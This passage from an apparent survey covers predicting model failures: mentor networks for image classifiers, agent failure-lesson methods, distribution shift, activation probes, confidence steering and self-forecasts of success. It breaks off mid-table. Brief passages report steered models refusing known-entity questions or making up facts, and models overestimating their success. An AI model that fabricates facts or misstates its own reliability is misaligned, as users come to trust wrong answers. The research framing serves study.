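Mentors learned most from adversarial errors, on all three datasets and for every pairing of designs. Han and Zhang attribute this to small attacks moving an image only just across the boundary between two categories, which shows the mentor where that boundary lies. Consistent with this, a mentor trained on the mildest version of one attack, PIFGSM, scored 74.3%, while one trained on the strongest version scored 49.7%, no better than guessing. A mentor trained on all nine sources scored 78.4%, only about four points more than the one trained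 on mild PIFGSM alone. The mentor's design also mattered. With adversarial training errors from a ResNet50 mentee on CIFAR-10, a ViT mentor averaged 73.1% and a ResNet50 mentor 61.9%.

The final version, SuperMentor, is a ViT trained on mild PIFGSM errors from ImageNet, which has a thousand categories. It averaged 70.4%, ahead of seven simpler or older methods. One of these predicts a mistake whenever the mentee's highest output probability is 0.7 or less. The detailed results for a ResNet50 mentee show where SuperMentor beats this method.

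| Test images | SuperMentor | Confidence threshold of 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 73.3% | 77.5% |
| Four corruptions (mean) | 69.0% | 73.2% |
| CW attack | 67.4% | 70.0% |
| PGD attack | 73.1% | 50.3% |
| Jitter attack | 70.3% | 50.4% |
| PIFGSM attack | 75.4% | 53.6% |

The threshold did better than SuperMentor on unaltered images, on each of the four corruptions and on one attack. SuperMentor's overall lead came from the other three attacks, where the mentee's confidence was almost useless. SuperMentor had trained on one of those three. The mentee's own output was therefore the better predictor for everyday images, though using it requires running the mentee.

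A score of 73.3% also means many false alarms. The ResNet50 mentee gets about 24% of ImageNet images wrong. If SuperMentor is equally accurate on right and wrong cases, then out of 1,000 images it catches 175 of the 239 mistakes but also flags 203 of the 761 correct answers, so fewer than half of its warnings are correct. Training on batches balanced between right and wrong answers also distorts its calibration. On CIFAR-10, where about 3% of answers are wrong, suppose a mentor trained this way predicts an 80% chance of a mistake, which is odds of 4 to 1. Multiplying those odds by the actual odds of a mistake, 3 to 97, corrects the probability to about 11%.

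Han and Zhang also tested each of 324 mentors on the mentee it had not trained on, so mentors for ResNet50 had to predict ViT's mistakes, and vice versa. Most mentors lost little accuracy. This helps anyone who replaces one classifier with another, but it suggests that the mentors learn mainly which images are hard for any network. Results on the ordinary ImageNet test images support that reading. ViT misclassified 561 images that ResNet50 classified correctly, and SuperMentor, trained on ResNet50's errors, predicted a mistake on 429 of them. All 429 predictions were false alarms when applied to ResNet50, SuperMentor's own mentee.

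SuperMentor was less accurate on image types further from its training data. It scored about 70% on photographs with swapped backgrounds, but 62.2% on artistic renderings and 62.6% on sketches.

### Failure conditions that people can read

A mentor's warning doesn't include a reason, but an engineer who wants to collect better training data needs a description of the failures. A decision tree is a simple way to get one when the inputs have named features. The program tries each feature as a yes-or-no question, keeps the question that best separates failures from successes, and repeats the process within each branch. Each end point of the tree then gives a condition and the failure rate under it.

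Suppose the addition model fails on 1,200 of 10,000 sums. A tree might split the sums by whether looking one column ahead settles every carry. If it does for 6,000 sums, of which 120 fail, and doesn't for the other 4,000, of which 1,080 fail, the tree's two end points would show failure rates of 2% and 27%.

The rates need checking on new data because the search favours groups that look bad by chance. If 200 unrelated groups of 50 sums all have a true failure rate of 12%, the worst group will typically have an observed rate of about 25%. Running the model on new sums from that group would give a rate of about 12%.

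Free text has no ready-made features, so a program has to derive groups from the inputs themselves. *EvalTree* (2025) describes a method for questions in a language-model benchmark:

1. A language model writes a short description of the capability that each question tests.
2. An embedding model turns each description into a vector, a list of numbers, so that descriptions with similar meanings lie close together.
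3. A clustering program divides the questions into groups by these vectors, then divides the groups again, down to single questions.
4. A language model names each group by summarising the descriptions inside it.

Measuring a model's accuracy at every node of the resulting tree produces a weakness profile, a list of the capabilities on which the model does badly. The grouping doesn't use the model's results, so the same tree works for any model, but a group can mix easy and hard cases. For example, "adding three-digit numbers" would include both 256 + 142 and 252 + 163, which requires carrying.

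Another approach has a language model compare failures with successes. A prompt in *TIDE* (2026) contains instructions that the tested model handled badly, others that it handled well, and reference answers for both. The language model's task is to identify the high-level capabilities that the tested model lacks and group related weaknesses. The successes help to rule out descriptions that fit everything in the record. The output is still a list of hypotheses without failure rates.

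Saban groups tasks by which models tend to pass or fail them, rather than by content. Across 2,664 tasks and 18 models, with one model left out at a time, the method predicted failures with an AUC of 0.88, meaning that it gave a randomly chosen failed task a higher predicted risk than a randomly chosen solved task 88% of the time. The groups also reduced the amount of testing needed. A sample of 50 tasks chosen using the groups scored 0.81 on Kendall's tau, which measures how well two rankings agree, while 50 random tasks scored 0.34.

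An AUC of 0.88 is good, but this method can group a task only after other models have attempted it. Part of the score must also come from tasks that almost every model fails, like the images that both mentees got wrong. A useful comparison would be a predictor that uses only the share of other models that failed each task.

*CritICL* (2026) provides some evidence that a failure profile, meaning how often a model fails in each of a set of ways, partly carries over from small models to a large one in the same family. The combined profile of the small models had a rank correlation with that of the large model of 0.91 for Qwen and 0.88 for Llama, though the exact frequencies changed with size. A profile from small, cheap models can therefore help researchers choose which weaknesses to look for first in a large, expensive one, but they still have to measure the large model's failure rates.

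### Agents that store patterns of failure

Some agents use the same kind of record to change what they do. *PreFlect* (Wang, Cao and colleagues, February 2026) has an agent check its plan against known types of failure before carrying it out. Reflexion and similar methods review an attempt only after it has gone wrong, which is too late if, for example, the agent has deleted a file.

The list of failure types comes from earlier runs. Wang and colleagues had the agent attempt each task in two question-answering datasets three times, and kept the tasks with both successes and failures. A language model compared the successful and failed runs on each task and identified the planning mistake that made the difference. Another model merged these diagnoses into categories, and the researchers removed the overly narrow ones by hand. Three remained: failing to check an answer against every condition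 in the question, choosing an unsuitable tool, and checking sources too superficially. Each category includes an example of a run that made the mistake and one that avoided it.

On a new task, the agent drafts a plan. A reflector, which is the same language model with a different prompt, compares the plan with the three categories. If the plan matches one, the reflector revises it. The reflector also checks any new plan the agent makes partway through the task.

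In one task, the agent had to find the meaning of a symbol on a website that no longer existed. After 14 failed steps, it planned to fetch an image of the site's banner from a web archive. The reflector labelled this an unsuitable choice of tool because the agent's browser couldn't retrieve images. The revised plan was to read the archived page's source code, which led to the answer.

Wang and colleagues tested PreFlect on GAIA, a set of 165 practical questions that involve browsing, files and several steps of reasoning. With GPT-4.1, PreFlect raised the share of correct answers from 46.1% for the basic agent to 58.2%, while Reflexion and a similar method, Self-Refine, each reached 49.7%. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, PreFlect raised the share from 50.3% to 59.4%. Adding it to a different agent, OWL, raised that agent's share from 50.3% to 60.6%. PreFlect increased the cost of the GPT-4.1 runs by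 about 18%.

| Version (GPT-4.1) | Correct | Tasks solved out of 165 |
|---|---|---|
| Basic agent | 46.1% | 76 |
| PreFlect without the failure list | 50.3% | 83 |
| PreFlect without re-planning | 51.5% | 85 |
| Full PreFlect | 58.2% | 96 |

Removing the failure list from the full version loses 13 of the 20 extra tasks. With one attempt at each of 165 tasks, every score has a standard error of about four percentage points from chance, so the order of the two middle rows means little.

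The gain may come from generally useful advice rather than from the reflector recognising plans that are likely to fail and leaving the sound ones alone. The reflector flagged 74% of the plans, and 65% of the errors it named were failures to check every condition in the question. Advice to check every condition would improve many plans, whether or not they were going to fail.

The main results don't report how often the flagged plans would have failed, which is needed to judge the flags as predictions. This rate is hard to measure because the agent revises a flagged plan before running it. One could run a random share of the flagged plans unrevised and count how many fail. The basic agent failed on 54% of the tasks, so flags placed at random would be right about half the time. Without a comparison to that baseline, the gains show that the advice is useful, but not whether the flags predict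 failure better than chance.

Agent-Reflex (Dong, Yang and colleagues, October 2026) stores its lessons by environment. An environment is a service with its own database and tools, such as a hotel-booking system. A lesson about the booking system can apply to any task that uses it.

Dong and colleagues built 557 environments modelled on widely used real services, with 60 automatically checkable tasks in each. To make the tools fail realistically, they collected 24,510 error messages from agents working on nine public benchmarks and sorted them into eight types, including server failures, denied permissions and timeouts. They then randomly replaced a fifth of the tool responses with errors of these types.

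Nine language models attempted the tasks. An analyser model paired successful and failed attempts at the same task, located the first wrong step, and wrote rules for avoiding or repairing the mistake. Pairs had to come from at least five tasks in each environment. This produced a library of 1,170 lessons, about two per environment. According to the lesson for hotel bookings, a payment link means that a booking has begun, not that anyone has paid, and the agent should read the booking record again.

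The next stage fine-tunes the agent, Qwen3-8B, a fairly small language model. The training program creates three types of example. In the first, it resets the environment to just before the first wrong step, gives the agent the relevant lesson and lets it continue. In the second, the agent starts the whole task again with the lesson. In the third, a simulated user delivers the lesson as a correction. The program keeps only the successful attempts. Before training, it deletes the lesson text from the first two types, so the agent learns to act as if it had read the lesson.

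The last stage is reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that leads to success. A quarter of the attempts take place with faulty tools. The program also scores each token (a word or piece of a word) that the agent wrote, once with the lesson in view and once without it:

Δ = log *P*(token | history and lesson) − log *P*(token | history)

Δ is positive when the lesson makes the token more likely. Training raises the probability of each of the agent's tokens in proportion to a weight between 0 and 1 that grows with Δ, so it most strongly reinforces choices that agree with the lesson.

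Agent-Reflex averaged 58.6 on five tool-use benchmarks, compared with 40.2 for the untrained Qwen3-8B and 53.6 for the best rival of similar size. On AgentNoiseBench, which adds faulty tool responses and confusing user messages, it scored 29.1, compared with 12.3 for the untrained model. Dong and colleagues did not use that benchmark's faults in training, so the test covers conditions outside the training data. Removing any one component lowered the score in both halves of the benchmark, by 1.4 to 4.6 points in one and 1.4 to 3.4 in the other. Removing the examples that resume just before the first wrong step caused the largest drop.

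It is less clear that storing lessons by environment caused the improvement. Agent-Reflex did better than SEED, the closest comparison, after 100 training steps on the same tasks. SEED is a training method that uses the same token scoring but draws its lessons from the agent's own attempts. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that the wide range of environments the library draws on may explain part of the difference, and that separating the causes would take further controlled experiments.

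Agent-Reflex provides weaker evidence of failure prediction than PreFlect. The finished agent has no access to the library and issues no warnings that could be compared with later failures. Faults derailed 28.5% of its attempts, compared with 56.1% of the untrained model's, so it fails less often, but this doesn't show that it could predict which attempts would fail. The library comes closer to an error model because each lesson includes the circumstances in which it applies, but a lesson's listed contents don't include a failure rate.

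### When the inputs change

Dong and colleagues also note that the library won't adapt if a service changes its tools or behaviour, so someone would have to collect the lessons again. Every error model has a version of this problem when the inputs it receives in use differ from those in its record, a difference called distribution shift.

New inputs usually arrive without correct answers, so a model's accuracy on them has to be estimated from the inputs alone. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) proved in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* that this is impossible in general without assumptions about how the new data differ from the old, even with perfect knowledge of the old data and unlimited unlabelled new data.

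For example, suppose a classifier declares a patient ill whenever a scan contains a shadow. At the first hospital, half of the patients are ill, and shadows appear in the scans of 90% of the ill patients and 30% of the healthy ones, so the classifier is right 80% of the time. At a second hospital, nobody has checked the diagnoses, but 78% of the scans contain a shadow, compared with 60% at the first.

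One explanation is label shift, in which more of the patients are ill but the disease looks the same as before. For shadows to appear in 78% of scans, 80% of the patients have to be ill, and the classifier's accuracy is then 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 86%.

Another possibility is that shadows have become more common but the chance of illness given a particular scan hasn't changed, which is called covariate shift. At the first hospital, 75% of patients with a shadow were ill and 87.5% of those without one were healthy. At the second, where 78% of patients have a shadow, accuracy would therefore be 0.78 × 0.75 + 0.22 × 0.875, or about 78%.

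The scans are identical in the two cases, but accuracy has risen in one and fallen in the other, so a method that gives the correct answer under label shift must give a wrong one under covariate shift. If neither assumption holds, the relation between shadows and illness could have changed in any way, and accuracy could be anything from 0% to 100%.

Garg and colleagues show that estimating accuracy for arbitrary classifiers is as hard as finding the best possible classifier, because accuracy figures can be used to work out the right answers. For example, the shadow rule and a rule that declares everyone ill disagree only about patients without a shadow, so the difference in their accuracy shows whether most of those patients are ill or healthy. Somebody who could estimate the accuracy of every rule could repeat this comparison for every kind of scan and build the best classifier from the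 results. An error model that worked under every shift would therefore need enough information to solve the original task at the new hospital.

Practical methods get around the result by making an assumption, often without stating it. Garg and colleagues' own method, Average Thresholded Confidence, finds the confidence threshold at which the share of answers below it equals the error rate on old data. It then assumes that the share below the same threshold will equal the error rate on new data. If the classifier is wrong on 20% of the old inputs, and 20% of its answers on them have confidence below 0.62, the threshold is 0.62. If 35% of the answers on new inputs fall below 0.62, the predicted error rate is 35%. In tests on image and text data with many kinds of shift, the estimates were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods. The method estimates the overall error rate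 but doesn't identify which answers are wrong.

The assumption fails when a classifier becomes wrong without becoming less confident. This happened with Han and Zhang's adversarial images, where the 0.7 threshold that worked on ordinary photographs performed near chance under three of the four attacks. SuperMentor still worked on those images because it had trained on one of the attacks, but its training helped less with sketches. Unlabelled data can't show which of these situations applies, so checking an error model after a shift requires at least some new inputs with known answers.

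## Signals inside a network that precede failure

SuperMentor's only input is the image given to the network whose mistakes it predicts. A researcher who can inspect the network can also use the numbers it computes on the way to its answer. Before a language model starts writing an answer, these numbers already carry some information about whether the answer will be correct.

### Activations and linear probes

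A language model splits text into tokens and passes them through a stack of layers. After each layer, every token has a list of numbers, usually a few thousand long, called its activations. The model's weights stay the same from one question to the next, but the activations depend on the question. The last token's activations can reflect all the text before it.

A linear probe is a small classifier that takes activations as its input. To predict success, it computes

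*P*(correct) = σ(*w* · *h* + *b*)

Here *h* is the list of activations and *w* holds one weight for each of them. The product *w* · *h* multiplies each activation by its weight and adds up the results, *b* is a constant, and σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*x*)) turns the total into a probability. Because the probe relies on a weighted sum, a good score means the information was already present in a simple form. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) gives an example of such a classifier, which, after some preprocessing, separated true statements from false ones with 94% accuracy using activations from layer 12 of Llama-3-8B.

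To train a probe that predicts success, a researcher gives the model thousands of questions and records the activations at the last token of each one. The model then answers the questions, and the researcher grades the answers. The researcher trains the probe on most of these pairs of activations and grades and tests it on the rest. The trained probe can estimate the chance of success on a new question before the model writes anything. It is an example of what Gollakota and colleagues call a representation-aware error model.

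Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, used an even simpler probe. They averaged the activations for questions the model got right (μ₁) and for those it got wrong (μ₀), and took the difference as a "correctness direction":

*w* = μ₁ − μ₀

score(*h*) = (*h* − μ) · *w* / ‖*w*‖

In the second line, μ is the midpoint between the two averages and ‖*w*‖ is the length of *w*. Suppose there are only two activations, and their averages are (3, 1) for right answers and (1, 1) for wrong ones. Then *w* is (2, 0) and the midpoint is (2, 1). A question with activations (2.5, 4) scores 0.5, which puts it half a unit from the midpoint towards the right answers. The score ranks questions but isn't a probability, so it can show discrimination but not calibration.

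### Transfer to new subjects

Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues fitted their probe to general trivia questions from TriviaQA and tested it on other subjects, using six models of 7 to 70 billion weights. They compared it with two methods that don't use the tested model's activations. One is an assessor, a classifier that predicts the model's success from another model's embedding of the question. The other is stated confidence, the percentage the model gives when asked how likely it is to answer correctly. The table gives the lowest and highest AUC among the six models.

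| Test questions | Probe | Assessor | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia (same source as training) | 0.73–0.83 | 0.76–0.85 | 0.50–0.64 |
| Birth years of notable people | 0.68–0.83 | 0.58–0.72 | 0.50–0.64 |
| Which country a city is in | 0.73–0.88 | 0.66–0.71 | 0.50–0.76 |
| Simple arithmetic | 0.78–0.86 | 0.34–0.53 | 0.50–0.91 |
| Olympic gold medals | 0.59–0.77 | 0.57–0.64 | 0.50–0.67 |
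| School maths word problems (GSM8K) | 0.50–0.60 | 0.56–0.60 | 0.50–0.60 |

On trivia, the assessor beat the probe for five of the six models. On the next four subjects, the probe scored highest in 22 of 24 cases, so what it learned from trivia carried over much better. Training the probe on about 160 trivia questions gave robust results, and 2,560 worked as well as all 48,540.

No method worked well on the word problems. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues suggest that recalling facts and reasoning about numbers rely on different internal mechanisms. But the trivia probe did well on questions like "What is 5 plus 2?", so arithmetic alone can't be the obstacle. A word problem takes several steps, and perhaps whether the model will get it right isn't yet settled when it has only read the question.

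Probes trained on a single subject worked reasonably well on that subject, but the directions they found on the smaller datasets were mostly at right angles. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues take this as a sign that some probes had picked up cues specific to one dataset. If the network had a single direction for "about to fail", the probes would have found more similar directions.

Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, got better results on mathematics by training probes on mathematical questions. For Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small model specialised in mathematics, the probe's AUC averaged 0.84 over three test sets. A classifier that used the words in the question scored 0.64, and one that used only its length scored 0.61. But for one general model of the same size, the length-based classifier did better than the probe, at 0.73 to 0.68. On programming problems,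 the best probe reached 0.91, but the word-based classifier scored as high as 0.86.

The probes became less accurate as models reasoned for longer. When GPT-OSS-20B went from its low to its high reasoning setting, its success rate rose from 86.6% to 92.0%, while the probe's AUC fell from 0.78 to 0.64. That AUC is an average over three test sets, one of which has only 30 questions. The model got 28 of them right at the high setting, so the two failures have a large influence on the average. Firmer evidence comes from a set of 2,975 competition problems, where the rank correlation between the probe's predictions and the measured success rates fell from 0.58 to 0.40. Part of that fall may be noise, since each success rate comes from five attempts and a model that almost always succeeds leaves few differences to predict. A real loss of accuracy would also make sense, because the probe uses activations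 from before the reasoning starts.

Lugoloobi and colleagues trained a probe for each model in a pool to predict the model's success on a question, then sent each question to the model with the best balance of predicted success and cost. On the MATH benchmark, this routing matched the strongest model's accuracy at about 70% lower cost. They did not test whether a probe trained on mathematics works on programming.

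### Controls for length, topic and difficulty

A probe can score well without finding anything specific to the network's own failures. If a model is bad at chemistry and good at geography, a probe that detects the topic will predict its failures. Lugoloobi and colleagues' word and length baselines guard against the simplest versions of this problem. *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026) extends this check to the words and lengths of answers, because its probes also use activations from after the model has answered.

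Limits on answer length can distort the labels too. Kirin (2026), in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, probed a 2.6-billion-weight model that runs its layers four times for each token. With a limit of 224 tokens per answer, 60.6% of its answers to school maths problems counted as correct, compared with 94.2% of the answers that could be marked when the limit was 448. Many of the "failures" under the tighter limit were answers cut off before they were finished, so a probe trained on those labels would have learned partly to predict length.

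When a probe is applied also matters. Kirin's earlier tests used the text up to the model's final answer line. An audit then found that 56% of the gradable responses to a set of logic questions already contained the correct conclusion by that point, so the probe may have been checking answers instead of forecasting them. Kirin repeated the test using only the first 48 tokens of reasoning, and only on responses that had not yet stated an answer. The probe reached an AUC of 0.758, compared with 0.515 for the probabilities of the tokens the model had written.

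It is hard to tell whether a probe detects a coming failure or just a difficult question. On another 1,164 logic questions, token probabilities combined with simple features of the question predicted success about as well as the activations did. Kirin therefore held difficulty constant by comparing right and wrong answers to the same question. The probe scored the right answer higher in 74% of 73 pairs. This is better than chance, but the result comes from one small model on one kind of task, and a language model fine-tuned on the same 48 tokens of text did about as well.

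Lugoloobi and colleagues distinguished what is hard for the model from what is hard for people, using competition problems with difficulty scores derived from students' results. Probes predicted these scores more accurately (rank correlations of 0.83 to 0.87) than they predicted the model's own success rate (0.40 to 0.64). But the probe trained on the model's results predicted the model's failures better than the difficulty scores did, so it had learned more than what is hard for people.

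A predictor trained on a model's activations could have learned what language models in general find hard. Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Masked by Consensus* by using another model's activations on the same question to predict whether a model would answer correctly. In most cases this worked about as well as using the model's own activations, partly because the models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematical ones. On the questions where they differed, a model's own activations predicted its success about 5% better for facts and no better for mathematics.

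This weakens one conclusion of Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues, who argue from the transfer results that activations contain a signal of the model's own competence. Their assessor used an embedding of the question, but another language model's activations would have been a stronger comparison. Ashuach and colleagues did not test transfer between subjects, so a model's own activations may still have an advantage there.

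### Prediction without internal access

Some methods need only the probabilities that a model assigns to tokens. Mi, Villavicencio and Moosavi (2025), in *From Input Perception to Predictive Insight*, used the probabilities of the tokens in the input. Their main measure is surprisal:

surprisal(*t*) = −log₂ *P*(*t* | preceding tokens)

A token with a probability of 1/8 has a surprisal of 3 bits. Mi and colleagues also measured the spread of the model's predictions at each position and how much each token helped predict the next. They fed averages and peaks of these measures to a small classifier, which estimated the chance that the model would misread the sentence.

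The task in the five test datasets is to decide whether a phrase is literal or figurative, as with an idiom, or whether a name stands for something related, as when "Washington" means the US government. Simple baselines, such as the average probability of the input, often had an F1 score of zero on idioms and metaphors. F1 combines the share of warnings that are correct with the share of errors that receive a warning. The new features improved on the baselines for every dataset and model family, most clearly for small models. But a classifier that never issues a warning also has an F1 of zero, so part of the improvement may come from issuing warnings more often rather than from ranking inputs better.

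In *How Language Models Fail*, Thoria, Jafari and colleagues (2026) used token probabilities in the model's written reasoning to compute five measures of uncertainty, including the gap between the two most likely tokens. They computed these measures over the first 128 to 2,048 tokens and over the whole text, and compared how well the early and full-text measures predicted a wrong answer.

Thoria and colleagues propose two kinds of failure. In committed failure, the model settles on a wrong approach early, so the early tokens best predict failure and including later ones weakens the prediction. In persistent uncertainty, the model never settles, and the whole text best predicts failure. They tested 23 configurations, most of them pairings of a model with a benchmark, and classed 14 as committed failure and nine as persistent uncertainty. The predicted direction held in 20 of the 23.

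That figure is weaker evidence than it looks. Thoria and colleagues classed a configuration as committed because an early stretch of text had predicted failure better than the whole text, then counted the same difference as a successful prediction, so all 14 committed cases had to succeed. Of the nine persistent cases, six went in the predicted direction and three were too close to zero to tell. A stricter test would classify each configuration using half of its questions and check the direction on the other half. The early text's average advantage was also small, at 0.013 on a scale from 0 to 1, even though Thoria and colleagues chose the best of up to six starting stretches for each committed configuration.

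A common method that takes a lot of computation has the model answer each question 15 times and treats disagreement among the answers as a warning. In one comparison on 198 difficult science questions, disagreement scored about 0.78 at detecting failures and the uncertainty of a single response scored about 0.42. Combining the two raised the score by 0.026 to 0.045, but with so few questions, each of these gains could be chance.

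Thoria and colleagues used some of the same benchmarks as the probe studies, including GSM8K. But they scored their predictions differently from Mi and colleagues, so the results don't show which approach is more accurate. Token probabilities are easier to obtain than activations, but they aren't always available. When Thoria and colleagues ran their tests, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro gave probabilities for only the 20 most likely tokens at each position, and Claude models gave none.

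### Changing the signal

These results are all correlations, so they do not establish whether the network's behaviour depends on the information a probe finds. Researchers test this by steering, which means adding a chosen vector to the activations while the model runs and observing what changes.

*Do I Know This Entity?* (2024) used sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite activations as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. Some features were active when the model recognised a name, such as that of an athlete or a film, and others when it did not. Steering the model with these features made it refuse questions about entities it recognised, and make up facts about unfamiliar entities when it would otherwise have refused. The autoencoders were trained on the model before its chat training, but their features still affected refusals in the chat version, which suggests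 that chat training made use of an existing mechanism.

This is causal evidence that recognition affects whether a model answers. Recognition is a sensible guide to whether the answer will be correct, but not a guarantee. When Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues asked Mistral 7B for A. A. Milne's birth year, it answered 1892 instead of 1882. This was one of the wrong answers their probe had rated most likely to be right. The model may well recognise the author of *Winnie-the-Pooh* without knowing when he was born.

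Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, steered the confidence of Gemma 3 27B as it answered factual questions with four possible answers and a fifth option to abstain. To build the steering vector, they took 25 questions on which the model strongly preferred its answer to abstaining and 25 on which the preference was slight, then subtracted the average activations of the second group from those of the first. The model had answered all 50 correctly, so the vector does not simply separate right answers from wrong ones.

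Without steering, the model abstained on 28.2% of the questions. Steering towards low confidence raised this to 66.5%, and steering towards high confidence lowered it to 7.0%. Kumaran and colleagues attribute 67% of the effect to a shift of probability from the abstain option to the real answers. This nearly restates the result, since the model picks the option with the highest probability. They also measured confidence when there was no option to abstain, which avoids this circularity. In all four models they analysed, that confidence predicted which questions the model would later decline. In GPT-4o, its effect was about ten times as large as that of question difficulty.

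However, the signal that controlled abstention did not predict failure well. Under the strongest low-confidence steering, Gemma answered 33.5% of the questions and got 59.2% of those right. Under the strongest high-confidence steering, it answered 93% and got 53.7% of those right. If steering changed only whether the model answered, it got about 51% of the extra questions right, so the questions it had declined were only slightly riskier than those it had answered. A probe on the activations just before the answer predicted correctness with an AUC of only 0.59. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) similarly finds that confidence can follow what a model will do more closely than whether it is right.

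*Fine-Tuning Enhances Latent Metacognitive Capability in Language Models* (ICML 2026) had Llama-3.1-8B state its confidence in one task and choose between answering a question and deferring in another, the Delegate Game. *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (2025) describes a game of this name designed to discourage models from relying on surface cues of difficulty.

Before any training on these tasks, Llama-3.1-8B's stated confidence already agreed better than chance with its uncertainty, measured by the spread of its probabilities over the possible answers in a separate run. Training on the game, where the only labels were "answer" and "delegate", also improved the confidence reports. The reported transfer is from delegation to confidence reports, and it does not establish that training on confidence reports would improve delegation. After training, a linear probe could recover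 the uncertainty more easily from the activations behind the reports. Changing the activations along the relevant directions changed the reports but had little effect on the accuracy of the answers.

That last result is useful because an intervention that damaged the answers might lower confidence simply by making the task harder. But the study judges a confidence report by how well it matches the model's own uncertainty, not by whether the answer is correct. A model that puts 95% of its probability on a wrong answer and reports 95% confidence would meet that standard perfectly while giving no warning of its failure.

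### Decodable is not the same as used

Being able to decode failure from a network doesn't show that the network contains a model of its failures, or that it uses one. In the addition example, a model adding 256 and 142 needs some representation of the fact that the tens digits sum to 9. This fact correlates with failure, so a probe trained on right and wrong answers will predict failures well. But the probe learned that correlation from the researcher's labels and stores it in its own weights. The network may represent only the digits and their sums, and not its own chance of being wrong.

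*When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) describes a small language model whose activations held information about logical validity that didn't reach its answers. The task was to judge whether a conclusion followed from some premises. The model's answers were right 50% of the time, no better than guessing, while a probe on its activations reached an AUC of 0.964 on the same trials. Part of that score came from how plausible the conclusion sounded, since a probe that never had the premises reached 0.817. When the invalid conclusion used the same words as the valid one with the roles swapped, the probe without the premises fell to 0.592, while the probe with them still scored 0.915.

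Kirin also tried to use the probe's signal to improve a model's answers, for example by steering along directions derived from probes and by running the layers more times on questions the probe marked as hard. None of these attempts worked, although the probe did help in choosing which finished answers to accept. The failures don't rule out that the model uses the signal, because a different intervention might have worked.

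Even when steering changes a model's behaviour, the signal being altered may not be an estimate of failure. In the entity study the signal is recognition. Kumaran and colleagues steered confidence, which was a poor predictor of success in the model they used. They also looked for any further information about correctness in the activations that affected abstention, and found none (an AUC of 0.51). The evidence supports the claim that language models use internal signals related to failure when they decide whether to answer. Showing that a model uses an estimate of its own failure rate would require a signal that tracks actual failures across different kinds of question and among equally difficult questions. Altering that signal would also have to change whether the model answers without changing the answers themselves.

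### From single inputs to conditions

A probe scores one input at a time, and its thousands of weights don't show which property of the input raised the risk. If a probe on the addition model gives 256 + 142 a 70% chance of failure, a researcher can send the sum to a calculator, but can't tell from the score whether the problem is the size of the numbers, the digit 6 or the tens column.

To recover the condition, the researcher could score thousands of sums with the probe and fit a decision tree to the scores, using features such as the number of carries and the total of each column. If the tree splits on whether the tens digits add up to 9, the probe may be detecting that condition. The researcher would still have to test whether the model fails more often on new sums of that kind, because the probe could be wrong about them.

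Pairs of nearly identical inputs give a stricter test. Changing 256 + 142 to 256 + 132 changes only one digit, but the tens digits now add up to 8, so no carry into the hundreds is possible. If both the probe's score and the actual failure rate drop across many such pairs, while other one-digit changes have no effect, the condition is probably right. The researcher could then copy the activations that represent the tens total from one sum to the other. If this also transfers the errors, the condition helps cause the failures.

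A person still has to suggest the features for this procedure. Mi and colleagues' more detailed measures have the same limit, because they need a dataset in which somebody has already marked the idiom or metaphor. Sparse autoencoders could supply candidates that nobody thought of, and one of their features, "the model does not recognise this name", is already a condition that people can read. To use it in an error model, somebody would have to measure how often the model fails when the feature is active and when it isn't.

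## Forecasting success before attempting a task

Fitting a probe requires access to a network's activations, but anyone can ask a language model how likely it is to succeed at a task. A model makes a self-prediction when it predicts its own behaviour or success without first producing that behaviour.

### Asking before and asking after

In one prompt from *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) give the model a programming problem and tell it not to solve it. They ask how likely a single attempt is to be correct, as a percentage, and warn that failing the problem later would be "a very costly mistake". In a separate conversation, the model writes code for the same problem and a program tests the code.

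Forecasting success before an attempt differs from rating a finished answer, which the model can check. Suppose a model gets 256 + 142 right in six attempts out of ten. The best forecast before an attempt is 60%. After the attempt, the ideal rating is 100% if the model's total is right and 0% if it is wrong.

If a model works through the whole problem in hidden reasoning before giving a percentage, it is rating a finished answer rather than forecasting success. On short tasks, Barkan and colleagues therefore set the reasoning budget to zero. This prevents the model from working out an answer in hidden reasoning before it gives its estimate, but it also prevents the model from reasoning about how hard the problem is without solving it.

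Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, distinguished two kinds of estimate. P(True) is the probability a model gives that an answer it has proposed is correct. P(IK), short for "I know", is the probability it gives that it can answer a question when no answer has been proposed. The models they trained learned to predict P(IK) well, but this ability carried over only partly to new kinds of task, where the predictions were poorly calibrated.

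### Single coding tasks

Barkan and colleagues first asked Llama, GPT and Claude models to estimate how likely they were to solve each of 1,140 short Python tasks from the BigCodeBench benchmark. Every model overestimated its success rate. Most still ranked the tasks better than chance, giving somewhat higher estimates to those they went on to solve.

Newer and more capable models were not generally better forecasters. Barkan and colleagues ordered the models in each family by general capability and found that overconfidence fell steadily across the Claude models, while discrimination seemed to improve. The Llama and GPT models showed no such trend. Most Claude models still ranked tasks less accurately than several of the Llama and GPT models.

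### Accepting or declining work

In the next experiment, the models had to act on their forecasts. Each task came as a contract that paid $1 for correct code and cost $1 for incorrect code, and the model could accept or decline. If the chance of success is *p*, the expected profit from accepting is

*p* × $1 − (1 − *p*) × $1 = $(2*p* − 1)

so a model that only wants to maximise its average profit should accept whenever *p* is above 50%.

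Suppose a model estimates that it has a 70% chance of succeeding at a contract when its real chance is 20%. That estimate implies an average gain of 40 cents, so the model accepts, but it will actually lose 60 cents on average. The decision follows correctly from the estimate, so the loss comes from the error in the estimate.

The following table extends this invented example to ten contracts, all of which the model accepts.

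| Contracts | Stated chance | Actual successes | Expected by the model | Actual profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five easier ones | 90% | 4 | +$4 | +$3 |
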